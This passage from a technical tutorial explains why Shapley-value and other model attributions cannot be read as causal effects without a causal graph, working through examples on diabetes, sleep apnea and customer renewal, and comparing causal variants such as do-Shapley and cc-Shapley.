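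Finally, the model has to be close to the true average outcome, and good predictions don't guarantee that its input effects are right. When Zhao and Hastie fitted three kinds of models to data on 398 cars, the models' partial dependence curves differed on whether acceleration raises or lowers fuel economy. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* used simulated car insurance claims, on which a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest average effects were all direct causes of the cost, such as damage to the car. In the random forest, two indicators of accident severity came fourth and fifth, although severity affects the cost only through other variables.

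Part of the reason is regularization, a penalty or limit that keeps a learning algorithm from fitting noise. It improves predictions by making the model simpler than the true relationship, but this can shift credit from a cause to a feature correlated with it.

Khademi and Honavar list two further assumptions that hold for a computer program but not always for people. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and everyone must receive the same version of the treatment. "Higher income" violates the second assumption if it can mean either a raise or a new job.

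### The Table 2 fallacy

A model that satisfies every condition for one feature usually violates them for another. In a chain A → X → Y where each unit of A raises X by 2 and each unit of X raises Y by 3, raising A by one unit raises Y by 6. But the best predictor of Y from both variables is 3X, which gives A a weight of zero because A adds no information about Y once X is known. Controlling for X removes A's effect from the estimate, as controlling for hypertension removed the effect of smoking in the simulated kidney data.

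One might conclude that X should be left out of the model. That is right for A, but suppose that A also raises Y directly, by 1 per unit. A is then a confounder for X, so an analyst who wants the effect of X has to control for A. If A and the noise in X both have a variance of 1, three regressions give the following weights:

| Features in the regression | Weight of A | Weight of X |
|---|---|---|
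| A only | 7 | – |
| X only | – | 3.4 |
| A and X | 1 | 3 |
| *True total effect* | *7* | *3* |

The total effect of A appears only in the first regression, and the total effect of X only in the third. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial that accompanies a program for drawing causal graphs, makes the same point about a similar graph. A regression must include X to estimate the effect of X, but including X prevents it from estimating the total effect of A. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces the problem to using one adjustment set for all the variables in a regression.

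*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) considers a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with age and smoking as confounders. In its graph, age influences smoking, both influence the chance of HIV infection, and all three influence stroke. A regression on all three features gives coefficients that look alike but have different meanings. The coefficient for HIV is a total effect. The one for smoking leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely. The one for age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

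They then add an unmeasured variable U that influences smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV remains valid, because controlling for smoking and age still blocks every backdoor path. But U now confounds the coefficient for smoking. The coefficient for age is also wrong, even though U doesn't influence age, because smoking is a common effect of age and U, and controlling for it associates the two. The researchers can't avoid this by leaving smoking out of the model, because the coefficient for HIV would then be wrong.

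Like such a table, a chart of SHAP importance gives one number per feature from a single model, so it is easy to read the same way. One model can still estimate several total effects correctly if the features don't influence each other and have no unmeasured confounders. But an analyst needs to know the causal graph to recognize this situation, and in most other situations needs a separate model for each effect.

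### When an input effect identifies a direct cause

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* aims for a weaker conclusion that requires less causal knowledge. It considers the average input effect of switching a feature from 0 to 1, under four assumptions:

1. The model gives the true conditional probabilities of the outcome.
2. The data include every relevant variable.
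3. No feature is an effect of the outcome, even indirectly.
4. Variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph implies it. (Researchers call this faithfulness.)

Its theorem states that the average input effect is then nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome.

One half of the proof is simple. If a feature isn't a direct cause, it adds no information about the outcome once all the direct causes are known. The other features include all the direct causes, so switching this feature never changes the true probability of the outcome. Every input effect is therefore zero, and so is their average.

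The other half has a gap. If the feature *is* a direct cause, faithfulness implies that switching it changes the probability for at least some people. The paper concludes that the average change can't be zero, but positive and negative changes can cancel. Suppose half of all patients take a drug that makes a certain complication more likely:

| | Chance of complication | Recovery without complication | Recovery with complication |
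|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Drug | 80% | 80% | 10% |

The drug raises recovery by 30 points for patients without the complication and lowers it by 30 points for those with it. Half of all patients have the complication, so the average input effect is zero, even though the drug is a direct cause of recovery and the example meets all four assumptions. A nonzero average identifies a direct cause, but to rule one out, the analyst has to look at the individual input effects.

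The theorem is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a complete graph. The analyst has to judge only whether each feature could be an effect of the outcome, not how every pair of features is related. The paper's example is a biologist who knows that genes influence the production of a protein but doesn't know how the genes influence each other. The conclusion is correspondingly limited, because the average input effect captures only the direct effect. An indirect cause, such as smoking in the chain through hypertension, gets zero, so a smoker can't use the result to decide whether to quit.

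In simulations with 40 to 80 variables, the paper reports close to 100% consistency between the direct causes and the features with nonzero average effects. As printed, the formula for this score can't give less than 100%, so the score is presumably the share of direct causes that the method found. If so, features wrongly identified as direct causes wouldn't lower it.

When the data lack some direct causes of the outcome, proxies for those causes also get nonzero effects. The paper accepts these proxies as suitable substitutes. They may be acceptable for judging whether a model relies on sensible information, but not for choosing a treatment, as with insulin in the kidney data. Some false positives are easier to detect. If a feature has an input effect but is independent of the outcome when considered alone, as breakfast was of diabetes, the paper advises dropping it from the list of possible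 causes.

### Why customers who report bugs renew

SHAP's own documentation includes an example where the conditions hold for some features but not others. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. Of the model's eight features, SHAP ranked the customer's discount, the amount spent on advertising to them and the number of bugs they reported as the three most important. Customers who reported more bugs seemed more likely to renew, and those with larger discounts seemed less likely to.

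Both patterns are real and help the finance department forecast revenue. But introducing bugs would not help the company keep customers. Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them. The sales force offers its biggest discounts to customers who seem to need the product least. The data do not include product need, so it is an unmeasured confounder for both features.

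In the simulation's code, product need affects renewal far more than discounts or bugs do. One more unit of product need, about one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of renewal by about 3.5 if everything else stays the same. Increasing the discount by 10 percentage points raises the odds by less than 4%, encountering one more bug lowers them by less than 2%, and reporting a bug has no effect.

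Dillon and colleagues compared the SHAP values with the true effects for each feature and looked for remedies:

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, about right | None needed |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Double machine learning |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, too small | Leave out later interactions |
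| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | None with these data |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | None with these data |

The attribution for the health of the regional economy can be read as a causal effect because, in the simulation, the economy is independent of the other features and of product need. With real data, an analyst could check for independence from the measured features but would have to rely on knowledge of the business for unmeasured factors such as product need.

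Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal. Interactions are therefore a mediator, and a model that includes them attributes part of the calls' effect to the interactions. Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone and got close to the true effect. This works because nothing in the simulation influences how many calls a customer receives.

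The graph also shows how to treat three features that the paper doesn't discuss in detail. Nothing in the graph influences the time since the last upgrade, so a model with that feature alone would be enough to estimate its effect. Estimating the effect of interactions requires controlling for sales calls. Monthly usage has the same problem as discounts, because product need influences both usage and renewal.

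### Double machine learning

Ad spend's attribution is wrong for a different reason. Ad spend depends only on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, both in the data, so the other features are a valid adjustment set. A model that had learned the true average outcome would give ad spend no effect. But ad spend summarizes two real causes in a single column, and regularization favors models that use fewer columns. XGBoost therefore used ad spend to capture part of their effects.

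Double machine learning corrects for this. The analyst first trains one model to predict the feature of interest from the controls and another to predict the outcome from the same controls, then subtracts each model's predictions from the actual values. For ad spend, this leaves the part that usage, upgrades and the other controls don't account for. The analyst then regresses the remainder of the outcome on the remainder of the feature, and the slope is the estimated effect. If advertising caused renewals, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades would predict should renew more often than predicted.

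A small calculation shows why both subtractions are necessary. Let Z be usage, let ad spend be D = Z + V, and let the outcome be Y = Z + noise, where Z and V are independent with variance 1. Ad spend has no effect. Suppose regularization makes the outcome model predict 0.8Z instead of Z. Subtracting only that prediction leaves 0.2Z in the outcome, and regressing this on D gives a false effect of 0.2/2 = 0.1. Now suppose the model of ad spend also predicts 0.8Z. Subtracting this leaves 0.2Z + V, and the slope becomes

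$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2^2 + 1} \approx 0.04.$$

Halving both models' errors would halve the first bias, to 0.05, but cut the second to about 0.01, because the second depends on the product of the errors. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) shows that the regularization bias of the simple approach typically shrinks more slowly than random error as the data grow. With more data, the simple approach's confidence interval therefore narrows around the wrong value.

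A flexible model can also memorize its training cases, which would leave little to analyze after its predictions are subtracted. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) uses cross-fitting to prevent this. The analyst randomly divides the cases into several parts and computes the remainders for each part with models trained only on the others.

Dillon and colleagues applied the method to ad spend, with the other seven features as controls. They found no evidence of an effect. The P-value was 0.85, so an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 85% of the time if the true effect were zero. For discounts, the same method gave a large negative estimate, although the true effect is positive. The method could not subtract the contribution of product need, and its output does not show the problem.

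Dillon and colleagues advise analysts who are unsure about a feature to control for it, because they think unnecessary controls tend to hide real effects, while leaving out necessary ones tends to produce false ones. This is reasonable when the feature is a confounder or a mediator, but it is bad advice for colliders. Controlling for glucose, for example, made breakfast seem to protect against diabetes.

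### Experiments

A company that wants to know what discounts do can assign them at random. Product need then no longer influences who gets a discount, so the backdoor path disappears even if the company can't measure need. The company could then estimate the effect from a predictive model trained on the results, provided the model's other features aren't consequences of the discount. Zhao and Hastie regard partial dependence curves as a source of hypotheses for such studies, not a replacement for them.

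Randomizing a feature isn't always possible, but Dillon and colleagues note that randomizing a nudge may be enough. For example, a company can't force customers to try a new part of its product, but it can email a random half of them about it. Suppose that 30% of those emailed try it and 62% renew, compared with 10% and 60% of the others. If the email affects renewal only by getting people to try the new part, and discourages nobody from trying it, then the 20-point increase in trying caused the 2-point increase in renewal. Trying the new part therefore raises the renewal rate by 10 points among customers who tried it because of the email. Statisticians call the email an instrumental variable.

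Other methods use situations that resemble an experiment. If customers with revenue above $5,000 a month qualify for a program, an analyst can compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it. If the company introduces a treatment to some groups before others, the analyst can compare how the groups' outcomes change over time. All of these methods estimate the effect of only the one thing that varied, in the population where it varied, so they don't justify a causal reading of the other bars in the SHAP chart.

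### Causal discovery

Causal discovery algorithms try to learn the causal graph from the data. For instance, *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm to find the graph among the features, and the IDA algorithm to estimate how strong the causal relationships are. PC starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent, either overall or after controlling for some of the others.

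With enough data, this can recover the whole graph of the diabetes example. Breakfast and diabetes are independent overall but become associated when glucose is held fixed, and among these three variables only a collider produces that pattern. The arrows must therefore be breakfast → glucose ← diabetes. For the chain A → X → Y, the algorithm can establish that X lies between the other two, but the reversed chain Y → X → A and a graph in which X causes both imply the same independences. Changing A would change Y only in the first of these three graphs. Timing can sometimes show which graph is right, since a cause can't come after its effect.

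PC also assumes that the data include all common causes, which rules it out for the customers, whose product need is hidden. Some other algorithms drop this assumption. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use causal discovery to explain image classifiers by recognizable properties of the image instead of pixels. Because these properties aren't inputs to the classifier, they aren't automatically protected against confounding as inputs are, and Sani et al. argue that a method has to allow for hidden common causes.

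Testing a proposed graph is easier than discovering one. *Reflection on modern methods* points out that every graph implies certain independences, which analysts can check. The graph of the subscription business, for example, implies that ad spend is unrelated to sales calls among customers with the same usage and the same time since their last upgrade. The graph would be wrong if the data contradicted this, but many other graphs would remain possible even if the data agreed.

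### Sensitivity analysis

When no experiment is available and a hidden confounder is likely, an analyst can still work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In a linear model with the measured controls held fixed,

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{true effect} + \gamma\,\delta,$$

where γ is the effect of one unit of the confounder on the outcome, and δ is the average difference in the confounder between people who differ by one unit in the feature.

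Suppose an analysis estimates that each additional 10 points of discount lowers the renewal rate by 4 percentage points. The analyst believes one unit of product need raises the rate by 20 points. If customers whose discounts are 10 points larger have, on average, 0.2 units less need, then γδ is −4 and the whole estimate comes from confounding. If they have 0.25 units less need, γδ is −5 and discounts raise the renewal rate by 1 point.

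The data can't determine δ, because nobody has measured product need. But the sales managers know how they choose who gets a discount, and a customer survey could give a rough idea of how much need varies. If the managers find a difference of 0.2 units plausible, the negative estimate isn't a good reason for the company to cut discounts.

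## Attributions computed with a causal graph

An analyst who has a causal graph, or is willing to assume one, can build it into the attribution. The graph can enter Shapley's formula through the value function, the choice of orders in which features are added, or both. The table shows four methods of doing this, with S as the group of features already added and X_j as the feature being scored.

| Method | Value function or contribution | What it targets | What it needs |
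|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, using only orders that put causes before effects | The prediction, with credit going to the earliest causes | A causal order, at least a partial one |
| Causal Shapley | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | Real-world effect on the prediction | A partial causal order and the source of any remaining associations |
| do-Shapley | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | Real-world effect on the outcome | A full graph from which the data determine every effect |
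| cc-Shapley | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S)]$ | Association with the outcome, without collider bias | A full graph with no hidden common causes |

### One model and one dataset

Heskes and colleagues mention obesity and sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, as two features that could be related in more than one way. Let A be a patient's body weight and X the severity of their apnea, both measured from the population average. The variance of A is 1, and people of weight a have an average severity of a. A model predicts how many hours of sleep a patient loses each week as f = x, ignoring weight. One patient has a = 2 and x = 3, so the scores must divide up the 3 hours by which the prediction exceeds the average.

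Once the severity is known, the prediction is 3 under every rule, and the rules differ only in v({A}), the value of knowing weight alone. Weight contributes v({A}) if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its ordinary Shapley value is half of v({A}), and severity gets the rest of the 3. Marginal filling-in sets v({A}) to 0, because the model does not use weight, and gives scores of (0, 3) for weight and severity. Conditional filling-in sets it to 2, the average severity of people who weigh as much as this patient, and gives (1, 2).

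Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019. Their method keeps conditional filling-in but drops every order in which an effect comes before its cause. If weight causes apnea, the only remaining order puts weight first, so weight gets the full 2 and severity gets 1.

Causal Shapley values keep all the orders but change the value function, so that v({A}) is the average prediction after an intervention on weight. If weight causes apnea, do(A = 2) raises the average severity to 2, and the scores are (1, 2). If instead a hidden gene raises both weight and severity, and weight has no effect on apnea, changing people's weight does not change their severity, so v({A}) is 0 and the scores are (0, 3).

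The two stories can produce exactly the same data. In one, X = A + E, where E is independent noise. In the other, the gene U has the distribution that A had before, and the equations are A = U and X = U + E. Nobody who sees only A and X could tell these apart. If the variables are normally distributed, there is also a third version in which apnea causes weight gain. Heskes and colleagues add a fourth, in which each feature influences the other until they settle into a balance. The scores for the same patient are:

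| How weight and apnea are related | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight causes apnea | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Apnea causes weight gain | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| A hidden gene causes both | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Each influences the other | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

A program that computes scores from only the model and the data receives the same input in every row, so it must return the same scores. But lowering this patient's weight from 2 to 0 would reduce the predicted loss of sleep from 3 hours to 1 if weight causes apnea, and leave it at 3 if a gene causes both. No method can determine which will happen from the data and the model alone, however many patients the dataset contains. Further assumptions sometimes make this possible. For example, some algorithms recover the graph from data if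 every equation is linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes, but the data alone can't guarantee that these conditions hold.

The table also shows a weakness of asymmetric Shapley values. With a hidden gene, neither feature comes before the other, so the method uses both orders and gives weight a score of 1, although changing weight would do nothing. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* has a corresponding table that includes a method combining restricted orders with the causal value function. This method gives (2, 1) if weight causes apnea and correctly gives (0, 3) if a gene causes both.

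### Choosing between asymmetric and causal scores

Restricting the orders has another drawback, which Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with a model that outputs 1 if two coin flips differ and 0 otherwise. The flips are fair and independent, so the average output is ½. If they differ, each flip gets an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. Suppose an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first flip to the second, which changes neither the data nor the model. The asymmetric Shapley values become 0 for the first flip and ½ for the second, because the first flip is always added first and is uninformative alone. Causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each and move away from ¼ only gradually as the arrow's strength grows. They are therefore safer when an analyst is unsure whether a weak influence exists.

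Heskes and colleagues still see a use for asymmetric scores when events follow each other in time and the reader wants to trace a result to its origin. They compared the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. An October day and a December day had similar temperatures (about 13 °C) and similar predicted rentals (6,117 and 6,241). Marginal scores were much the same for both days and mainly reflected temperature, even though 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric scores put most of the weight on the season. Causal scores put weight on both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

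An analyst can compute causal Shapley values without a complete graph by sorting the features into groups in causal order and stating, for each group, whether the associations within it come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. In the bicycle example, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, two seasonal variables second and four weather variables last. They assumed mutual influence among the weather variables because they had no good account of how wind, humidity and temperature affect each other. This shortcut assumes that no hidden common cause affects features in different groups.

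Causal Shapley values equal marginal Shapley values if the analyst puts all the features into one group and assumes that their associations come from hidden common causes. They equal conditional Shapley values if the analyst instead assumes that the features influence one another. Anyone who interprets marginal or conditional scores as real-world effects on the prediction is therefore also assuming a causal graph, usually without considering whether it is plausible.

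The method can also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the average output when the feature's value is entered into the model and the distribution of the features still missing stays the same. The indirect part comes from the intervention's effect on that distribution. If weight causes apnea, weight's score of 1 is entirely indirect and severity's score of 2 is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part.

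Whether the indirect part belongs in an explanation depends on the question. *Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods, separates questions about the model from questions about the world. It recounts an example by Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly in which a moving company hires people by gender alone. Gender is associated with lifting capacity, so conditional scores give lifting capacity some of the credit and make the model look less biased than it is. Causal Shapley values avoid this, because changing someone's lifting capacity doesn't change their gender. But if the company hires by lifting capacity alone, causal Shapley values give gender some credit for its influence on lifting capacity. This is useful for finding out whether gender affects who gets hired, but not whether the model itself uses gender.

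### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022. The value function is the average outcome after an intervention, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], and it doesn't require a predictive model. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an employee's salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. Education also helps people gain seniority. To find the value of education alone, marginal filling-in combines the employee's degree with the age and seniority of random people, which ignores the effect of education on seniority. Conditional filling-in uses the ages of people who have that degree, as if getting a degree could change someone's age.

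The intervention do(education = e) leaves age alone and lets seniority respond. Age influences both education and salary, so it is a confounder, and the backdoor formula gives

$$v(\{\text{education}\}) = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{education} = e, \text{age} = a]\; P(\text{age} = a).$$

Seniority doesn't appear in the formula because it is a mediator. Other groups of features need other formulas. If there are hidden confounders, some effects may have no formula, in which case the data can't determine the scores even if the graph is correct.

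A feature that does not cause the outcome, directly or indirectly, gets a do-Shapley value of zero. The scores add up to the difference between the average outcome after setting every feature to the employee's value and the overall average outcome. They do not generally add up to the employee's salary minus the average salary, because people with the same features can earn different amounts. Parafita and colleagues prove that the remainder can count as the noise's score if the noise is added to the outcome and no hidden variable confounds the outcome. An employee who earns $4,000 more than the average for people with the same direct causes of salary would then get a noise score of $4,000.

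*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rightly distinguishes do-Shapley values from causal Shapley values, because explaining the model f and explaining the outcome Y can lead to opposite conclusions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. The two quantities agree if the model has learned the true average outcome, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and no hidden variable confounds the features with the outcome.

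### Breakfast and diabetes again

In the diabetes example, breakfast and diabetes both raise measured glucose, and neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes. If the model now gives the exact probability of diabetes, its output is practically zero for the patient who ate 110 grams of carbohydrate and had a glucose reading of 129, compared with an average of 0.15.

When the outcome is diabetes itself, both do-Shapley values are zero, because no intervention on breakfast or glucose changes the share of people who have diabetes.

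Replacing Y with f changes the graph, because a prediction is an effect of all the inputs from which the program computes it. Giving everyone 110 grams for breakfast leaves the average prediction at 0.15, since their glucose rises by exactly as much as the program allows for. Bringing everyone's glucose to 129 with a drip raises the average prediction to about 0.345, because many of these people ate too little to account for such a reading. Doing both brings it down to practically zero. The causal Shapley value of breakfast is therefore

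$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.345) \approx -0.17.$$

Martin and Haufe found the same negative pattern when they computed causal Shapley values for a trained model. So even with a perfect graph and a perfect predictor, a big breakfast looks protective if the reader uses a score about f to answer a question about Y.

A doctor who wants to know which measurements are evidence of diabetes gets no help from do-Shapley values either, since they give zero to the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley (short for "causal context") for this purpose. It treats the feature under study differently from the others, which they call its context:

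$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The analyst observes X_j but intervenes on the context S, then averages over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. Observing X_j lets it count as evidence even if it is an effect of the outcome. Intervening on S cuts the arrows into S, so a collider such as glucose can't create a false association between its causes.

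Breakfast gets a score of zero, because it is unrelated to diabetes both on its own and when somebody sets glucose with a drip. The glucose reading of 129 alone leaves the probability of diabetes at 0.15, because it lies halfway between the average readings of people with diabetes (149) and without it (109), and the two groups have the same spread. Once breakfast is set to 110 grams, the same reading lowers the probability to almost zero. Glucose therefore gets a score of ½(0) + ½(−0.15) = −0.075.

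| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

The cc-Shapley scores account for only half of the difference between this patient's probability and the average. Martin and Haufe accept that the scores generally don't add up to the full difference, as a consequence of treating the feature and its context differently. A reader therefore can't use the scores to divide a prediction into shares.

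Asymmetric Shapley values look best in this table, since they add up and assign zero to breakfast. Martin and Haufe object that the method handles mediators inconsistently. If smoking causes kidney disease only through hypertension, smoking is added first and gets full credit for its association with the disease. If an infection causes inflammation, which causes fever, and the model predicts infection, fever must be added after inflammation and gets no credit, although fever, like smoking, is two causal steps from the outcome. With cc-Shapley, smoking and fever each get half the score they would get alone.

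Despite its name, cc-Shapley doesn't measure causal effects. Suppose the records in the kidney disease example contain only insulin prescriptions and diabetes. Insulin is informative alone but uninformative once we intervene to set diabetes status, so its cc-Shapley value is half its single-feature score. Its do-Shapley value is zero, which is the correct causal effect.

Martin and Haufe tested the method on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They compared one feature's regression weight by itself with its weight after accounting for a second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the weight far from its original value, while intervening on it left the weight unchanged. They learned each graph from the data, which was possible because the simulated systems were linear and had non-normal noise and no hidden causes. In a dataset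 of eight proteins with a known graph, PKC by itself had a slightly positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. This fits the theory, but there are no known correct attributions for these proteins to check the results against.

### Computing do-Shapley values

With 20 features there are more than a million groups, and do-Shapley values need the effect of intervening on each one. The original approach derives a separate formula for every group, such as the one for education, and fits models to the terms in it. Parafita and colleagues replace this with a single simulation:

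1. Starting from a known graph, fit an equation with a noise term for every variable, so that simulated cases have the same distribution as the real ones.
2. To intervene on a group of features, replace their equations with this person's values.
3. Simulate many cases and average the outcome.

The fitted equations needn't match the true ones. If the graph and the data determine an effect, every set of equations that has the right graph and reproduces the data gives the same value for it.

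They tried this on 30 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, where they could compute the correct scores. Models that fitted the data better gave more accurate scores, and a linear model did poorly because it couldn't reproduce the distribution. The approach also worked when they hid a common cause of two features but the effects were still identifiable. However, they gave every fitted model the correct graph.

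Many groups are also redundant. If A affects B and only B affects the outcome, then intervening on both has the same effect as intervening on B alone, because setting B blocks A's effect. Parafita and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reduces each group to its essential members and reuses earlier results. They tested it on random graphs of up to 20 features. When each possible arrow had a 10% chance of existing, the algorithm removed about 90% of the evaluations in the larger graphs. The benefit was smaller in one case with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, where the running time fell from 26 minutes to 21.

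Witter and colleagues used the same redundancy to compute the scores exactly. In a chain of 20 features, intervening on any group has the same effect as intervening on only the member closest to the outcome. This leaves 21 different cases to evaluate, including the one with no intervention, instead of 1,048,576. In the worst graphs no groups are redundant, but in the graphs Witter and colleagues learned for 156 real datasets, the number of different cases was often far below the maximum. Once their method had evaluated every case, only rounding error remained, while standard sampling methods still had errors after twice as many evaluations.

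They also prove that the data determine all the do-Shapley values if and only if the data determine the effect of intervening on each single feature. An analyst with 20 features can therefore check 20 effects at the start, instead of discovering during a long computation that the data don't determine the effect of intervening on one of about a million groups of features.

These are large improvements in computation, but they don't show whether the scores describe the world correctly. Witter and colleagues assumed the learned graphs were correct, so their error measures only how accurately a method computes the scores that a given graph implies. The computational savings disappear if every feature directly affects the quantity under study, which is usually the case when an analyst explains a prediction, because every feature is an input to the model.

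### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* learns the graph with the PC algorithm, so the user doesn't have to supply one. It then computes causal Shapley values, multiplies each one by that feature's share of all the estimated total effects on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets an attribution of zero.

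One test in *Causal SHAP* uses simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer. They also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values, gave coffee an importance of 1.95. *Causal SHAP* gave it zero, and its scores for smoking and stress were also closest to the reference values, with a reported error of 0.017, compared with 1.64 for the next best method. The paper calls this a root mean squared error, but the numbers show it is a sum of squared errors. The reference values are SHAP scores from a model without coffee, so the test doesn't compare the scores directly with causal effects.

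Such a comparison reveals a problem with the method's weights. In the simulation, one more point of smoking raises the risk by 2 and one more point of stress raises it by 1.2. If a model has learned these effects exactly, the causal Shapley values for a person one point above average on both are 2 and 1.2, which match the correct effects. *Causal SHAP* multiplies them by 2/3.2 and 1.2/3.2 and rescales the results to add up to 3.2, which gives about 2.35 and 0.85. This counts the strength of each cause twice, so the stronger cause gets too much credit and the weaker one too little. For a person one point above average in smoking and about 2.8 points below average in stress, the weighted scores add up to zero, and the rescaling step divides by zero.

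On real data, the paper used an insertion test, which adds features to the model's input one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures how well the model predicts. *Causal SHAP* had the highest AUROC on both datasets, with 0.8594 against 0.8589 for the next best method on irritable bowel syndrome, and 0.6271 against 0.6263 on colorectal cancer. These leads are far smaller than the standard deviations over five runs, which were between 0.015 and 0.025. Like tests that delete features, this one favors methods that give high scores to features that help prediction, whether or not those features are causes.

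### Credit for arrows and for noise

Some methods assign credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. An early example is Shapley Flow (2021). Sun and colleagues argue that it treats only features without causes of their own as sources of influence, and so misses what an intermediate feature adds by itself. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow at a time. For example, it could give the model a patient's real weight while the patient's apnea still responded to a random weight. Each feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

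If weight causes apnea, DAG-SHAP gives the earlier patient scores of (2, 1), the same as asymmetric Shapley values. Weight gets credit for the severity it would be expected to produce, and apnea for the extra unit. The methods differ when a cause and its effect interact within the model. For two coin flips that differ, joined by an arrow of zero strength, DAG-SHAP gives scores of 1/6 and 1/3, while the asymmetric scores are 0 and 1/2. The DAG-SHAP scores are closer to the original 1/4 each, but adding the arrow still changes them even though it represents no causal effect.

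Sun and colleagues object to causal Shapley values because these include interventions on an effect but not its cause, such as setting apnea severity to 3 while weight stays random. They consider this incoherent when the patient's weight partly caused that severity. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to trace how this patient's severity arose. But a doctor who treats apnea with a breathing device intervenes this way, and needs to know what happens when severity changes but weight stays the same.

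Janzing and other colleagues proposed intrinsic causal contributions in 2024. Their method divides the uncertainty in a target, such as its variance, among the noise terms of the variables. If apnea is X = A + E, where A is weight and E is apnea's own noise term, and both have a variance of 1, half of the variance in apnea comes from weight and half from that noise term. The result describes a population rather than explaining a single prediction. Sun and colleagues add that the method needs stronger assumptions than a graph, because a graph and data generally don't determine the noise terms. In the diabetes example, the method gives both features zero, as do-Shapley does.

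### When the graph is wrong

Few analysts know the full graph of a medical or financial dataset, and any mistakes in it carry over to the scores. If a gene causes both obesity and apnea but the analyst draws an arrow from weight to apnea, weight's causal Shapley value is 1 instead of 0. The scores add up to 3 either way, so checking the efficiency property doesn't reveal the mistake. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is sensitive to a wrong graph. The simulation also lacks double robustness, which lets some causal estimators give the right answer even if one of the two models they rely on is wrong. An error in one variable's equation can also spread to every variable downstream of it.

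An analyst who is unsure of some arrows can compare the attributions under each plausible graph. Bucur describes a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in which Tannista Banerjee and colleagues considered three plausible partial graphs. Conclusions that hold under every plausible graph are safer than those that depend on one. In the apnea example, severity gets at least 1 in every row of the table, whereas weight gets between 0 and 2.

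### The effect of a single action

Even with a correct graph, a Shapley value does not measure the effect of an intervention. If weight causes apnea, reducing the patient's weight from 2 to 0 lowers the prediction by 2 hours, but weight's causal Shapley value is 1. That value is an average that includes the order in which severity is fixed at 3 first, so that weight can no longer change the prediction. The asymmetric score for weight is 2, which happens to be correct here. But the same method gives severity 1, although a treatment that reduces severity from 3 to 0 lowers the prediction by 3 hours.

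Sun and colleagues make a related distinction between attribution and effect estimation, using a model of heart attack risk. On average, one more unit of body mass index (BMI) raises the predicted risk by 1 percentage point, and one hour less sleep raises it by 2. For a person whose BMI is 30 instead of 25 and who sleeps 5 hours instead of 7, the average effects add up to 9 points. But this person's predicted risk may be 11 points higher, because the two problems make each other worse. Sun and colleagues argue that average effects don't determine how to divide those 11 points between BMI and sleep, so attribution is a separate task.

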